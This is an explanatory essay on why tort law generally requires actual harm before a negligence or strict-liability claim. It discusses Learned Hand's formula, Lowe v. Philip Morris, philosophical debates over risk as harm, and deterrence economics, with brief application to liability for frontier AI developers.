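# Liability for Harm That Has Not Yet Happened: Why Tort Law Waits for Injury, and What That Means for Catastrophic AI Risk

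## What a tort claim needs, and why harm completes it

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. A surgeon who amputates the wrong leg commits one, and so does a driver who runs someone over while looking at a phone. Crimes are prosecuted by the state instead, though the same act can be both a tort and a crime. Most tort law in the United States is state law. Judges there and in England made most tort law by deciding individual disputes. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for the US Congress, identifies at least three purposes of tort law: compensating people for wrongful injuries, deterring conduct that may injure, and punishing those who wrongfully injure others.

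A claimant who succeeds usually gets money. Compensatory damages cover the actual loss, so someone who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a neighbour's fence may have to pay the neighbour $3,000. They can also cover pain and suffering, which have no set price. If the conduct was egregious, a court may add punitive damages to punish and deter. Less often, the claimant gets an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something.

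People endangered but not harmed by someone else's conduct normally get no damages, however careless the conduct or grave the danger. This matters for any technology whose worst accidents have not happened yet. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that American tort law already covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer whose negligence leads to physical injury or property damage may have to pay for it. Until such harm occurs, the people at risk will rarely have a claim.

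### The four elements of negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove four elements: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, the claimant suffered harm, and the breach caused that harm.

Duty is seldom an obstacle to a claim when someone is hurt in an ordinary accident. Everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to people whose bodies or property their conduct foreseeably endangers, even without a contract or earlier dealings. A motorist owes it to a cyclist she has never met. Some relationships carry a stricter duty, such as a doctor's duty to meet the standard that prevails in the medical community.

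Breach means falling short of reasonable care, and the best-known way of deciding what care was reasonable comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, a tug's crew moving barges in New York Harbor threw off a line between two rows of them, and six barges soon broke adrift. One, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in its hull, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps nearby could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The judges had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss for leaving it unattended.

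Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent when

B < PL.

PL is the expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of a $1 million accident, PL is $10,000. A defendant who failed to remove that chance was careless if doing so would have cost $4,000, but not if it would have cost $30,000. Hand put no figures into the formula and introduced it with the word "possibly". He looked instead at the short January days and the wartime harbour, where crews were constantly moving barges, and concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner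 therefore recovered only two thirds of the loss from the sinking.

Everything in the formula describes the situation before the accident, so a defendant can be in breach on a day when nothing goes wrong. If an owner leaves a barge unattended in a crowded harbour on ten equally risky working days, and it breaks loose on only one of them, the owner was equally careless on all ten.

To prove causation, the claimant must first show that the injury would not have happened without the breach. If the cyclist rode out of a side street so suddenly that an attentive driver would also have hit him, the driver's phone use did not cause the injuries. The claimant must also show proximate cause, a link between breach and injury direct enough that judges think it fair to hold the defendant responsible. This requirement usually rules out injuries that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

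The last element is the harm requirement. A negligence claim fails unless the claimant has already suffered a kind of harm that courts recognise. Bodily injury and property damage qualify. Purely financial loss, such as the revenue a shop loses when an accident closes its street, generally does not, and distress alone qualifies only within limits that vary from state to state.

### No harm, no claim

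There is little dispute that tort law generally requires harm. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2022) argue for abolishing the requirement, but they describe it as an almost universal convention that dates back to the early nineteenth-century English law reports in which negligence first appeared as a separate tort. Schwartz and Appel (2024), two lawyers who want courts to keep the requirement, call injury the traditional linchpin of tort liability in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts Proposes Abandoning Tort Law's Present Injury Requirement*.

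The rule applies to everyday carelessness as well as unusual hazards. A driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody may get a fine, but no parent can sue him. If a doctor prescribes the wrong drug and the patient never takes it, the patient can't sue for malpractice.

The Oregon Supreme Court's *Lowe v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2008) is the cleanest test of the rule. Patricia Lowe had smoked the equivalent of a pack of cigarettes a day for more than five years. She sued Philip Morris and four other tobacco companies on behalf of herself and about 400,000 Oregonians with a similar history. She did not claim to be ill, but said that the companies' negligence had significantly increased her risk of lung cancer and that she therefore needed periodic CT scans, which can find a tumour while doctors still have a good chance of curing it. She asked the court to set up a supervised programme of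 scans, help quitting smoking, and public education. Her complaint capped the value at $74,000 a person, or about $29.6 billion in total.

The companies asked the trial judge to dismiss the case before hearing any evidence, and at that stage a court must assume that everything the claimant alleges is true. So the judges assumed that the companies had been negligent, that the added risk was significant and that the scans were reasonable and necessary. Lowe still lost at all three levels of court, because the claim lacked one element, which was harm.

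Lowe claimed two harms, her increased risk of cancer and the cost of the scans. On the first, the Oregon Supreme Court held that under its earlier decisions a threat of future harm is not enough. It quoted a leading treatise, *Prosser and Keeton on Torts*, which traces the rule to the "action on the case", an older form of lawsuit from which negligence grew and in which proof of damage was essential. The court noted that Lowe did not allege any present physical effect from smoking or that cancer was certain to follow. On the second, the court accepted that scans cost money but treated the cost as a purely financial loss, which in Oregon supports a negligence claim only if the defendant owed some duty beyond ordinary care.

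An earlier decision by the same court seemed to help Lowe. A patient had died, and the court left open whether losing a 30 per cent chance of survival might count as an injury. In Lowe's case, the judges answered that the patient had plainly suffered harm, and that the open question was whether the doctors' negligence had caused it.

The Oregon judges decided *Lowe* on precedent, so the case is better evidence of what the rule is than of whether it is right. Courts in other states had divided over whether to award the cost of medical tests to people who are not yet ill, and the judges said that both sides had well-reasoned arguments. They declined to say which side they would have preferred if there had been no precedent.

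Lowe sued in a state court. In a US federal court she would have faced a further obstacle, because the Constitution requires a claimant to have "standing", a concrete injury that gives the court power to hear the case. This requirement is separate from the elements of negligence. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the U.S. Supreme Court held that 6,332 people suing a credit-reporting company lacked standing for one of their claims, because they had not shown that the risk they complained of had materialised. As JD Supra, a legal news service, reports, Justice Kavanaugh made a comparison with someone who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and gets there unhurt. A claimant at risk of future harm may be able to seek an injunction to prevent it, but cannot claim damages for the risk alone.

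### When the clock starts

Harm also determines the timing of a claim. A claim "accrues" on the day when all its elements exist and the claimant could first sue. A statute of limitations then gives the claimant a set number of years to sue. Because negligence requires harm, the claim does not accrue, and the limitation period does not normally start, until the claimant has suffered an "actual loss", as the Oregon judges put it, again following the treatise.

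This protects people whose diseases take decades to appear. Justice Walters, who wrote separately in *Lowe*, cited average delays between exposure and occupational cancer of 18 years for asbestos and 25 years for arsenic. If a three-year limit began on the day of exposure, the typical asbestos worker would lose his claim 15 years before he had cancer. The rule that defeated Lowe's claim therefore also preserves the claim of a smoker who does fall ill.

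It also creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to let people sue earlier. If a court let exposed people claim the cost of scans at once, those who waited until they were ill might be too late to sue. Walters thought this need not follow. Limitation periods exist to stop stale claims, so a ruling on the last day to sue does not settle what the first day should be. But she called the problem of serving both purposes "puzzling" and did not offer a solution.

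### Claims that look similar

Even after *Lowe*, someone already injured by negligence can recover for what the injury is likely to bring later, including future medical bills. In the 1973 Oregon case *Feist v. Sears, Roebuck*, a cash register fell on the claimant's head, and her damages included a sum for her future susceptibility to meningitis, though she did not have the disease and might never get it. The tobacco companies in *Lowe* conceded that if Lowe had alleged and proved a present physical harm, she could have recovered for her fear of cancer and her increased risk of it.

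So a claimant with a head wound can recover substantial damages for a probability of disease that would bring an uninjured claimant nothing. Litigants therefore have a lot at stake in what counts as a present injury, and *Lowe* left part of that question open. The majority did not define "present physical harm", and Walters thought a detectable change in the body might be enough even without symptoms.

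Some torts do not require harm, although Adar and Perry note that scholars often wrongly describe it as a requirement of tort law in general. The standard exception is trespass to land. A stranger who walks across a field without permission commits trespass even if he leaves no mark, and the owner can sue to vindicate the right to keep people out. Battery, which is intentional harmful or offensive contact, does not require physical injury. In cases like these a court may award nominal damages, a token sum that records the violation, but they are not available in negligence. A person who has only been near a danger is unlikely to succeed in trespass or battery either, because someone or something must have crossed the boundary or touched the body.

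### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm that results from its activity or product even if it took every precaution worth taking. The claimant does not have to show that the burden of a precaution (B) was less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss (PL).

One branch covers defective products. The claimant must prove that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused an injury. Another covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. Many American courts define these activities using the Restatements, which are summaries of judge-made law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners, publishes them for courts to follow if they choose. The *Restatement (Second)*, as a Kansas court set it out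 in *City of Neodesha v BP Corporation*, lists factors for judges to weigh, including a high degree of risk, the likelihood that any harm will be great, and whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk. The *Restatement (Third)*, in the text Lewis & Clark Law School gives its torts students, has a shorter test. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is "not one of common usage".

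Shavell (2024) criticizes the second condition. He accepts that the activity should have to be dangerous, but argues that also requiring it to be uncommon exempts hunting, construction and natural gas transmission, however dangerous they are. He also questions the requirement's origins, since it appears to have been invented for the first Restatement. Frontier AI development would at least meet this requirement, since few firms do it. Van der Merwe et al. think it could conceivably qualify as abnormally dangerous, but add that courts are reluctant to lengthen the list of such activities.

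Strict liability still requires harm. Both Restatements impose liability for harm that results from the activity, and the older one confines it to the kind of harm whose risk made the activity abnormally dangerous. If a crate of dynamite explodes and injures a neighbour, the company storing it is strictly liable. If the crate slips off a trolley and breaks a visitor's foot, the visitor has to prove negligence. If the neighbours live beside the dynamite for thirty years and it never explodes, they have no claim for damages under either rule.

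Continental law has much the same rule. Liability for fault requires damage under articles 1240 and 1241 of the French Civil Code and section 823 of the German Civil Code.

### A leak that exposes 1,000 people

Suppose a chemical plant leaks, and 1,000 neighbours each take in enough of the chemical to give them an extra 2 per cent chance of a disease. The disease takes years to develop and costs each person who gets it $500,000 in treatment, lost earnings and suffering. For simplicity, suppose also that the chemical has no other effect on the body and that doctors can tell which cases it caused.

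The expected harm to each neighbour is 0.02 × $500,000, or $10,000. For all 1,000 it is $10 million. About 20 of them will fall ill, and nobody can say in advance which.

Suppose the owner could have prevented the leak with a $1 million valve, and that without the valve the chance of a leak was one in four. Then PL was a quarter of $10 million, or $2.5 million, well above B, so the owner was in breach before anything escaped. On the morning after the leak, the neighbours can prove duty, breach and exactly how much risk the owner imposed on them, but under the ordinary rule none of them has a negligence claim.

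The claims arise later and one at a time, as people fall ill. Each is for $500,000 and has its own limitation period. If all 20 people sue, all win and the company can still pay, it will pay about $10 million in total, the same as the expected harm on the day of the leak. The other 980 or so bore the same $10,000 risk but will never have a claim. If a court classed the plant's work as abnormally dangerous, the 20 would no longer have to prove that the valve was worth buying, but the 980 would still get nothing.

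## Why the law waits for harm: arguments about wrongs and freedom

The owner of the leaking chemical plant endangered all 1,000 neighbours equally, but only the 20 or so who fall ill will ever have a claim. Some writers defend this result by arguing that the owner did not harm the rest. Others argue that the owner did not even wrong them. Harming someone means leaving them worse off, while wronging them means violating one of their rights. A trespasser who leaves no mark on a field wrongs its owner without harming him.

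The philosopher Thomas Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, illustrates the difference between wronging and harming someone with a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam. Adam never notices the car. On several plausible accounts Beth wrongs him, but whether she also harms him is a separate question. If she wronged him without harming him, a court has no loss to compensate, though it could still declare that she wronged him or order her to stop. If she did not wrong him, he has no complaint against her.

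### A duty not to injure

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, two American tort scholars, defend the harm requirement by looking at what the duty of care is a duty to do. The argument of Goldberg and Zipursky (2002), in *Unrealized Torts*, runs roughly as follows:

1. The duty in negligence is a duty to take care not to injure people. It is not a duty to avoid creating risks.
2. Someone who carelessly creates a risk and injures nobody has therefore not completed a wrong against anyone.
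3. Tort law gives a claim only to a person whom the defendant has already wronged.
4. So a person who has only been at risk has no claim.

Criminal law has "inchoate" or incomplete offences, such as attempted murder, but Goldberg and Zipursky hold that there are no inchoate torts. They see tort law as a system of "civil recourse", which gives people who have suffered a wrong a way to act against the wrongdoer through the courts. On that view, people are entitled to sue because they have been wronged, not because suing helps prevent accidents.

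Adar and Perry dispute the description of the duty, pointing out that negligence law has never imposed an absolute duty to avoid harm. A driver who takes reasonable care and still hits a child has breached nothing, so they conclude that the duty must be to keep risk down to a reasonable level. But a duty not to injure people *carelessly* would also clear the careful driver. The two descriptions lead to different results only when someone is careless and nobody gets hurt, which is the case in dispute. Goldberg and Zipursky's first premise therefore fits the existing rule well, but it needs further support to justify the rule.

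### Room to act

One such reason is that waiting for harm protects freedom. Most people are careless now and then, such as when they glance at a phone while driving or leave ice on the front step. If every lapse gave a claim to everyone it endangered, people would face lawsuits over accidents that never happened. Goldberg and Zipursky say that the harm requirement creates a "buffer zone for free action", without which people would probably find tort law "burdensome, if not intolerable".

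Adar and Perry reply that the standard of care already balances one person's freedom against another's safety. Under Learned Hand's formula, someone exceeds the freedom the law allows by skipping a precaution that would have been less of a burden than the expected harm it would have prevented. They can cite Ernest Weinrib, a leading defender of the harm requirement, who wrote that it is hard to argue that a defendant should be free to act negligently.

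This is a good answer to anyone who claims a right to be careless, but a weaker one to the complaint about lawsuits, because careful people benefit from the buffer too. At present, a careful driver doesn't have to defend himself against every pedestrian who thought he came too close. Adar and Perry accept that such concerns could justify exceptions to their proposal.

The strength of the argument from freedom depends on the defendant. It is strong for someone whose carelessness consists of many brief lapses of attention. It is much weaker for the plant's owner, who had time to consider a $1 million valve and decided against it. Goldberg and Zipursky also make exceptions to the argument. They would allow some claims for fear after exposure to an objective threat of injury or disease, and they compare these claims to the old tort of assault.

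### Injury as what singles out the claimant

Weinrib's own defence starts from the fact that a tort judgment takes money from a particular defendant and gives it to a particular claimant. He argues that the reason for taking the money must therefore also be the reason for giving it, a requirement he calls "correlativity". Careless conduct may endanger everyone on a street, but on his account the injury makes one of them the victim of the defendant's wrong. Without an injury, "there is no sufferer to whom the actor is liable". He accepts that who gets hurt is a matter of chance and can look morally arbitrary.

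Adar and Perry answer that the duty of care already links the defendant to particular people. The defendant owes them that duty, as Weinrib himself insists, and they can complain when the defendant breaches it.

The leak shows where each side is right. The duty is owed only to the 1,000 neighbours, 20 of whom later fall ill. Those 20 have a reason to receive $500,000 that the others lack, but living next door seems reason enough to object to a plant without a valve. If the danger extended to everybody in the country, however, the duty would single out no one, and Weinrib's argument would regain much of its force. A claimant with no injury would be, in the words of the tort scholar Kenneth Abraham, "a mere member of the public toward whom the defendant behaved improperly". Complaints of that kind usually go to a regulator.

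### Risks as estimates

Heidi Hurd, a legal philosopher, denies that a risk is something one person can do to another. In *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (Hurd 2003), she criticises George Fletcher's 1972 argument that people should pay for harm when they had imposed more risk on their victims than their victims imposed on them. She argues that if the unequal risk is what is unfair, the harm is irrelevant, and people should be "taxed for risks, not sued for harms". A man who keeps an ocelot, a wild cat, would then owe his neighbours money from the day he brought it home.

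She thinks this would be a mistake, for the following reasons:

1. If the laws of physics fix in advance what will happen, at least for events on an everyday scale, then each event has a probability of either one or zero.
2. A statement that something has a 2 per cent chance of happening therefore describes the limits of someone's knowledge.
3. A person cannot suffer a wrong from the limits of someone's knowledge.
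4. So nobody is wronged until a risk turns into harm.

One of her examples, taken from Lawrence Crocker, is a bullet that misses a man's head by an inch. If the laws of physics determined its path, it was never going to hit him. Another is a pedestrian who walks under a heavy safe hanging above the pavement. The safe does not fall, and the pedestrian never finds out it was there. Hurd finds no way in which the pedestrian's life has gone worse.

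Whether she is right about the leak depends on what "2 per cent" means. If it was physically determined from the first morning who would fall ill, then 20 neighbours were certain to get the disease and 980 were certain not to. The 2 per cent reflects only that the doctors couldn't tell them apart. If the disease depends on a genuinely random event in a cell, the leak gave all 1,000 neighbours a real 2 per cent chance of getting it.

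The figure could also be a frequency, meaning that 20 out of every 1,000 people with this exposure get the disease. Hurd accepts that frequencies are objective, but a frequency describes a group, and every person belongs to many groups. A neighbour might face 2 per cent as a resident, 5 per cent as a resident over sixty, and 1 per cent as a resident over sixty who has never smoked. The statistics don't determine which figure is *hers*. Hurd raises a version of this problem against Fletcher, who has to decide which risks are of the same kind before he can compare them. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, concludes that imposing a risk in the frequency sense should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if liability requires harmfulness.

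Adar and Perry respond that courts deal with real threats, which claimants must prove with evidence. That is true, but an estimate backed by good evidence is still an estimate. The weaker step in Hurd's argument is the move from knowledge to wrongs. Suppose a man fires a rifle through the wall of a house he believes is occupied, and physics had already settled that the bullet would miss everyone inside. He didn't know that, and it seems natural to say that he wronged them by firing. Even if determinism shows that he did them no harm, Hurd also needs the maxim "No harm, no foul" to conclude that he did them no wrong, and that maxim is the claim her opponents reject. Trespass, in existing tort law, is a counterexample to it.

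Hurd admits that she gives "wrongdoing" a narrower meaning than it has in ordinary English. She does so to separate a person's blameworthiness, which she calls culpability, from the wrongness of an act. The man with the rifle may be highly culpable, and the state may have good reason to prosecute him, but in her view tort law deals only with wrongs that need repair.

### Whether being put at risk is itself a harm

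Several philosophers hold that imposing a risk of harm can itself be a harm, which would give Adam and the 980 neighbours a claim without changing the harm requirement. Rowe attributes this view to Claire Finkelstein, whose article *Is Risk a Harm?* appeared in 2003, and to two later writers, John Oberdiek and Adriana Placani. According to a student essay in *LEX LOCI 2013* (2013), Finkelstein holds that exposure to risk should count as a harm equivalent to traditional ones such as physical injury.

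The main opponent is the legal philosopher Stephen Perry (not Ronen Perry, Adar's co-author). The student essay sets out his objection using a common definition, on which harming someone means setting back one of their legitimate interests, in this case physical health. In a deterministic world, someone with full information could divide the neighbours on the first day into those whose health the leak will damage and those it won't affect. The leak harms only the first group, and the harm to them is the damage to their health, so the risk is not an additional harm.

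Finkelstein replies that Perry has assumed what he needs to prove, namely that only bad outcomes are harms that deserve compensation. That objection seems fair, but if exposure doesn't set back the neighbours' health, her side still has to say which interest it does set back.

Oberdiek's answer is autonomy, the ability to choose among safe ways of living. Adar and Perry call risk-as-harm "highly dubious" but list several bad effects that a risk can have before it materializes. People may live in fear, pay for tests or higher insurance premiums, find that their house is worth less, or avoid places they used to enjoy. These effects are real, but most depend on someone knowing about the danger, and Adam suffers none of them. They support claims for fear or the cost of tests, but it remains unclear what the bare risk adds. Scheuerman goes further in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*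 (2024), arguing that risk alone sets back no interest and that courts should not compensate it.

Suppose that a year after the leak, researchers develop a blood test that shows exactly which 20 neighbours will fall ill. Before the test existed, a court that counted risk as harm could have awarded each of the 1,000 neighbours $10,000. Now 980 of them learn that they were never going to get the disease. If their harm was the estimate of their risk, the test has removed it without changing anything in their bodies. A broken leg doesn't disappear when doctors learn more about it. If the disease is genuinely random, no such test is possible and Finkelstein's position is much stronger. A court would therefore have to decide whether the disease is random, or adopt a rule that works either way.

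Even if risk is objective, deciding whether a person's risk has increased requires a baseline. Placani notes this problem and points to two possible tests that Stephen Perry discusses. A "counterfactual" test compares the person's position with what it would have been without the defendant's conduct. A "historical worsening" test, which Perry prefers, compares it with what it was before. Suppose a doctor carelessly fails to give an exposed neighbour an antidote, and the neighbour's risk is 2 per cent both before and after the appointment. The risk has not increased under the historical test, but it has under the counterfactual test, because the antidote would have reduced it to zero.

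Heinzerling and Hoffman (2001), in *Tortious Toxics*, avoid these puzzles by proposing a separate tort for people exposed to toxic substances. The injury would be to the victim's dignity and autonomy, which makes the tort similar to battery and trespass, and victims would not have to prove a particular probability of disease. They also argue that courts should give fear after a toxic exposure more weight than fear after a narrow escape, rather than less, because someone who has just avoided a falling beam knows he is safe, while someone exposed to a toxic substance may wait decades to find out.

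Their proposal would cover the 1,000 neighbours, who took in a chemical without agreeing to it and now have to live with the uncertainty. It would not cover Adam, who was not touched by anything and never felt afraid, or the people living beside the plant before anything leaked.

### Breach as a wrong in itself

Adar and Perry do not need to show that risk is a harm. Their argument from coherence uses the elements of negligence as courts already state them:

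1. A defendant who fails to take reasonable care breaches a legal duty.
2. To breach a legal duty is to commit a legal wrong, and the law must respond to a legal wrong with some form of redress.
3. The breach is complete before any harm occurs.
4. So the law must offer redress before any harm occurs, and the harm requirement forbids it.

They find the same contradiction in both leading accounts of duty, since each makes carelessness wrongful from the moment it happens. The two accounts divided the judges in the New York case *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Chief Judge Cardozo held that a claimant must show "a wrong" to herself, because the defendant owes the duty to particular people. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes the duty to society as a whole, and wrote that an unreasonable act is negligence whether or not damage follows.

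Courts could remove the contradiction by dropping the duty. People would then be legally free to act carelessly as long as they paid for any resulting harm, and damages would become a price. Adar and Perry prefer to drop the harm requirement instead. They concede that this argument does not apply directly to French or German law, which structures liability for fault differently.

"Contradiction" is probably too strong. The argument depends on the claim that every breach of a legal duty must lead to redress for someone, but a legal system can respond in other ways, such as by fining a driver who speeds past a school. It can also define a wrong as complete only when two elements are present, which is how Goldberg and Zipursky understand negligence when they say that a claimant must establish a "realized" wrong. Still, Adar and Perry have identified an awkward result, since a judge who follows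 Cardozo has to tell the neighbours that the owner breached a duty owed to them but that 980 of them have no redress.

They also argue that careless conduct is unfair to the person it endangers because it breaches a duty to that person, threatens interests as important as life and health, and treats the person as less than an equal. This argument doesn't depend on legal vocabulary. A careless driver takes more freedom than he is entitled to and leaves a pedestrian with less safety than she is entitled to. All of this is still true if the car misses her, or if she never knew it was there.

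This seems right about Beth and Adam, and it is the best reason to think that the harm requirement leaves some real wrongs unaddressed, but it does not show that Adam is entitled to money. Adar and Perry agree that injury makes a moral difference. If a carelessly fixed tile falls from a roof and breaks a passer-by's nose, he has a claim to compensation that the unhurt people beside him do not.

### Two careless drivers

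Suppose two drivers each look at a phone for five seconds while driving at the same speed on similar streets. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 million injury. One driver hits a child who steps into the road, and owes $1 million, while the other gets home without hitting anyone and owes nothing. Philosophers call this a problem of moral luck, the idea that how we judge people may depend on things outside their control.

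Luck enters tort law at other points too. *Tort Law and Moral Luck* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2007) mentions a driver born less skilful than average and another who hits a person with an unusually fragile skull. *Accident Law for Egalitarians* (Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann, 2006) treats luck as part of a broader challenge to the fairness of the present system. *The case against moral luck* (Enoch and Marmor, 2007) acknowledges, however, that there does *seem* to be a morally significant difference between reckless driving and reckless driving that kills someone.

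Christopher Schroeder's 1990 article on liability for increasing risks contains a scheme that would treat the two drivers alike. As Adar and Perry describe it, people would be liable for creating unreasonable risks and would owe nothing more if harm followed. They would pay into a fund that would compensate people injured by the same kind of activity. Each driver would pay $10,000, the expected harm. A hundred such drivers would pay a total of $1 million, enough to cover the one injury they would be expected to cause. After the leak, the plant's owner would pay $10 million at once, and each neighbour who fell ill would collect $500,000 from the fund.

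Schroeder defends this as corrective justice, the principle that a person who wrongs another must put it right. Adar and Perry object that it would be very expensive to run and that it resembles a system of administrative fines more than tort law. David McCarthy makes a related proposal, that people should be liable for imposing risks. Stephen Perry and Arthur Ripstein object that this approach does not fit negligence law. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend McCarthy's proposal against their objections.

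The example of the two drivers is a strong argument against the harm requirement if the purpose of damages is to punish, since the drivers are equally to blame. It is weaker if the purpose is repair, because someone has to bear the cost of the child's injuries, and the driver who carelessly caused them is a better candidate than the child. Hurd can agree that the drivers are equally culpable and still say that only one of them has wronged anybody. In any case, equal blame is a reason for the lucky driver to pay something, but not for the pedestrian he missed to receive anything. In Schroeder's scheme she would get nothing, like the 980 neighbours who stay well.

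### What each argument leaves open

None of the arguments for the harm requirement supports paying compensation for risk alone. They differ on what else, if anything, an endangered person could ask for.

| Argument for requiring harm | What it leaves for someone endangered but unhurt |
|---|---|
| Negligence is a duty not to injure (Goldberg and Zipursky) | No claim for a completed tort, but possibly a court order before injury |
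| People need room to act (Goldberg and Zipursky) | Usually nothing, with exceptions for some serious threats |
| Injury singles out the claimant (Weinrib) | No claim, though the reasoning has less force against an order that would protect everyone exposed |
| Risks are estimates, so risking is not a wrong (Hurd) | Nothing in tort, though the state may punish the conduct |
| Risk is not a harm (Stephen Perry, Scheuerman) | No compensation for the risk, but the reasoning does not rule out remedies that need no loss |

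Adar and Perry would keep the rule that compensation requires a loss, but would let an endangered person sue for other remedies, such as an injunction, a token sum, punitive damages, the profit the defendant made by skipping the precaution, or a payment equal to the expected harm.

Goldberg and Zipursky reject the theory behind that list but accept one item close to it. They think that when exposed people ask for regular medical tests, courts should treat this as a request, made before any tort is complete, for an order requiring the defendant to fund the tests. They say this explains why courts have been reluctant to award such claimants a lump sum.

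## Why the law waits for harm: arguments about cost and incentives

Someone who agrees that the plant's owner wronged all 1,000 neighbours might still want courts to wait until people fall ill. If the prospect of paying damages later already makes the owner careful, requiring payment earlier may not make anyone safer. Allowing earlier claims would also bring the courts many more cases, most of them from people who will stay well.

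### How a later bill deters

Suppose that before the leak the company could have bought a $200,000 seal instead of the $1 million valve. The seal would have cut the chance of a leak from 25 per cent to 10 per cent. A leak causes about $10 million of illness.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of a leak | Expected harm | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 25% | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
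| Seal | $0.2 million | 10% | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Valve | $1 million | 0% | $0 | $1 million |

Under strict liability, the last column is also the company's own expected cost, which is lowest if it buys the valve, years before anyone could sue. Under negligence, a court would treat the valve as reasonable care, because it costs $800,000 more than the seal and prevents a further $1 million of expected harm. A company that buys the valve spends $1 million and owes nothing, while one that stops at the seal is negligent, so it spends $200,000 and faces another $1 million in expected damages.

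Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of tort law, gives the general version. Let x be the amount spent on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm an accident would do. The best level of care, x*, is the one that minimises

x + p(x)h.

A strictly liable injurer bears this whole sum and so chooses x*. Under negligence, if courts set the standard of care at x*, an injurer who spends less bears the whole sum, while one who spends x* bears only x*. Spending x* is cheaper, so both rules produce the same level of care without making anyone pay damages before harm occurs.

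But Shavell shows that people engage in risky activities too often under a negligence rule, because careful injurers do not pay for the harm they still cause. If a careful haulier makes $30 from a trip that causes an expected $50 of harm to others, negligence law gives him no reason to cancel it. Damages for risk would not change this if claimants still had to prove negligence, because the haulier has not been negligent.

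### When the bill loses its force

The calculation works only if the company expects someone to sue it, can pay, and knows how large the risk is. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, builds the first two conditions into the formula. If q is the probability that a victim sues and y is what the injurer owns, the injurer minimises

x + p(x) × q × min{h, y}.

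The last term is the smaller of the harm and the injurer's assets, since nobody can pay more than they have. If a lawsuit is certain and the assets cover the harm, this formula is the same as the earlier one. Otherwise, the injurer takes too little care.

Suppose only a third of the neighbours who fall ill can trace the disease to the plant. The company's expected damages without any precaution drop from $2.5 million to about $830,000, which is less than the price of the valve. With the seal, its expected total cost, including the seal itself, is about $530,000. So it buys the seal, and the neighbours still face a 10 per cent chance of a leak. It would make the same choice if it owned only $3 million, or if it could pay in full but thought a leak was a fifth as likely as it really was.

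The company must also still exist when people fall ill. If a disease takes 20 years to appear, the company may have closed by then, and the managers who rejected the valve will probably have retired.

Adar and Perry add insurance and the biases of judges, injurers and victims to the reasons liability imposed after harm fails to prevent accidents. They argue that earlier lawsuits could prevent some of the accidents that the ordinary rule misses. Their argument is most persuasive before the leak, while a court can still make the company fit the valve. Once the chemical is in people's bodies, no order can remove the risk, and damages for that risk deter only companies that expect to pay them in future. But such damages still have an advantage over the ordinary rule, because neighbours can claim while the company still exists and without waiting to trace 20 separate illnesses.

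This theory describes an injurer who calculates costs, and does not establish how real companies, doctors or drivers behave. Shavell calls his survey mainly theoretical and refers readers to Kessler and Rubinfeld (2006) for evidence. Changes in the law offer one way to test the theory. When a state caps the damages patients can win from doctors, or replaces lawsuits over car crashes with no-fault insurance, under which each driver's own insurer pays, carelessness costs doctors or drivers less. If liability had been preventing medical errors or crashes, those errors or crashes should become more common.

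If they did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because liability might never have deterred anyone, or insurance might already have weakened its effect. A doctor whose premiums never change has little to lose from a lawsuit. The arithmetic shows that liability imposed only after harm can deter carelessness, but not how much it does.

### Paying twice

Suppose courts kept the ordinary claim for illness and added a claim for the risk. After the leak, the company pays each of the 1,000 neighbours $10,000, or $10 million in total. Later, 20 of them fall ill and collect $500,000 each, another $10 million. The company has paid $20 million for $10 million of harm, or 2PL if PL now means the expected harm once the leak has happened.

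Deducting the first payment from the second reduces the total slightly, because the deduction applies only to the 20 people who fall ill, while the other 980 keep their $10,000. Each of the 20 gets another $490,000, which brings the total to $19.8 million. In general, the expected payment per person is PL(2 − P), or 1.98 times the expected harm when P is 2 per cent.

Easterbrook (2002), in *In the Matter of Bridgestone/Firestone, Inc., Tires Products Liability Litigation*, used the same calculation when he rejected a lawsuit on behalf of millions of car owners. Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers failed unusually often in the late 1990s, and the companies replaced many of them. Owners whose tyres had worked properly wanted compensation for the risk of failure, which they said had reduced the resale value of their cars. A trial judge had let them sue in two nationwide groups covering more than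 60 million tyres and 3 million vehicles.

In Easterbrook's example, a manufacturer sells 1,000 widgets for $10,000 each. Ten of them fail and injure their buyers, who lose $50,000 each, or $500,000 in total. The other 990 buyers then claim that a widget with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $50,000 loss was worth $500 less than they paid. If they win, they collect $495,000, and the manufacturer pays $995,000 in all, including the $500,000 for the injured buyers. Easterbrook concluded that paying both groups would overcompensate buyers as a whole and lead manufacturers to spend too much on safety.

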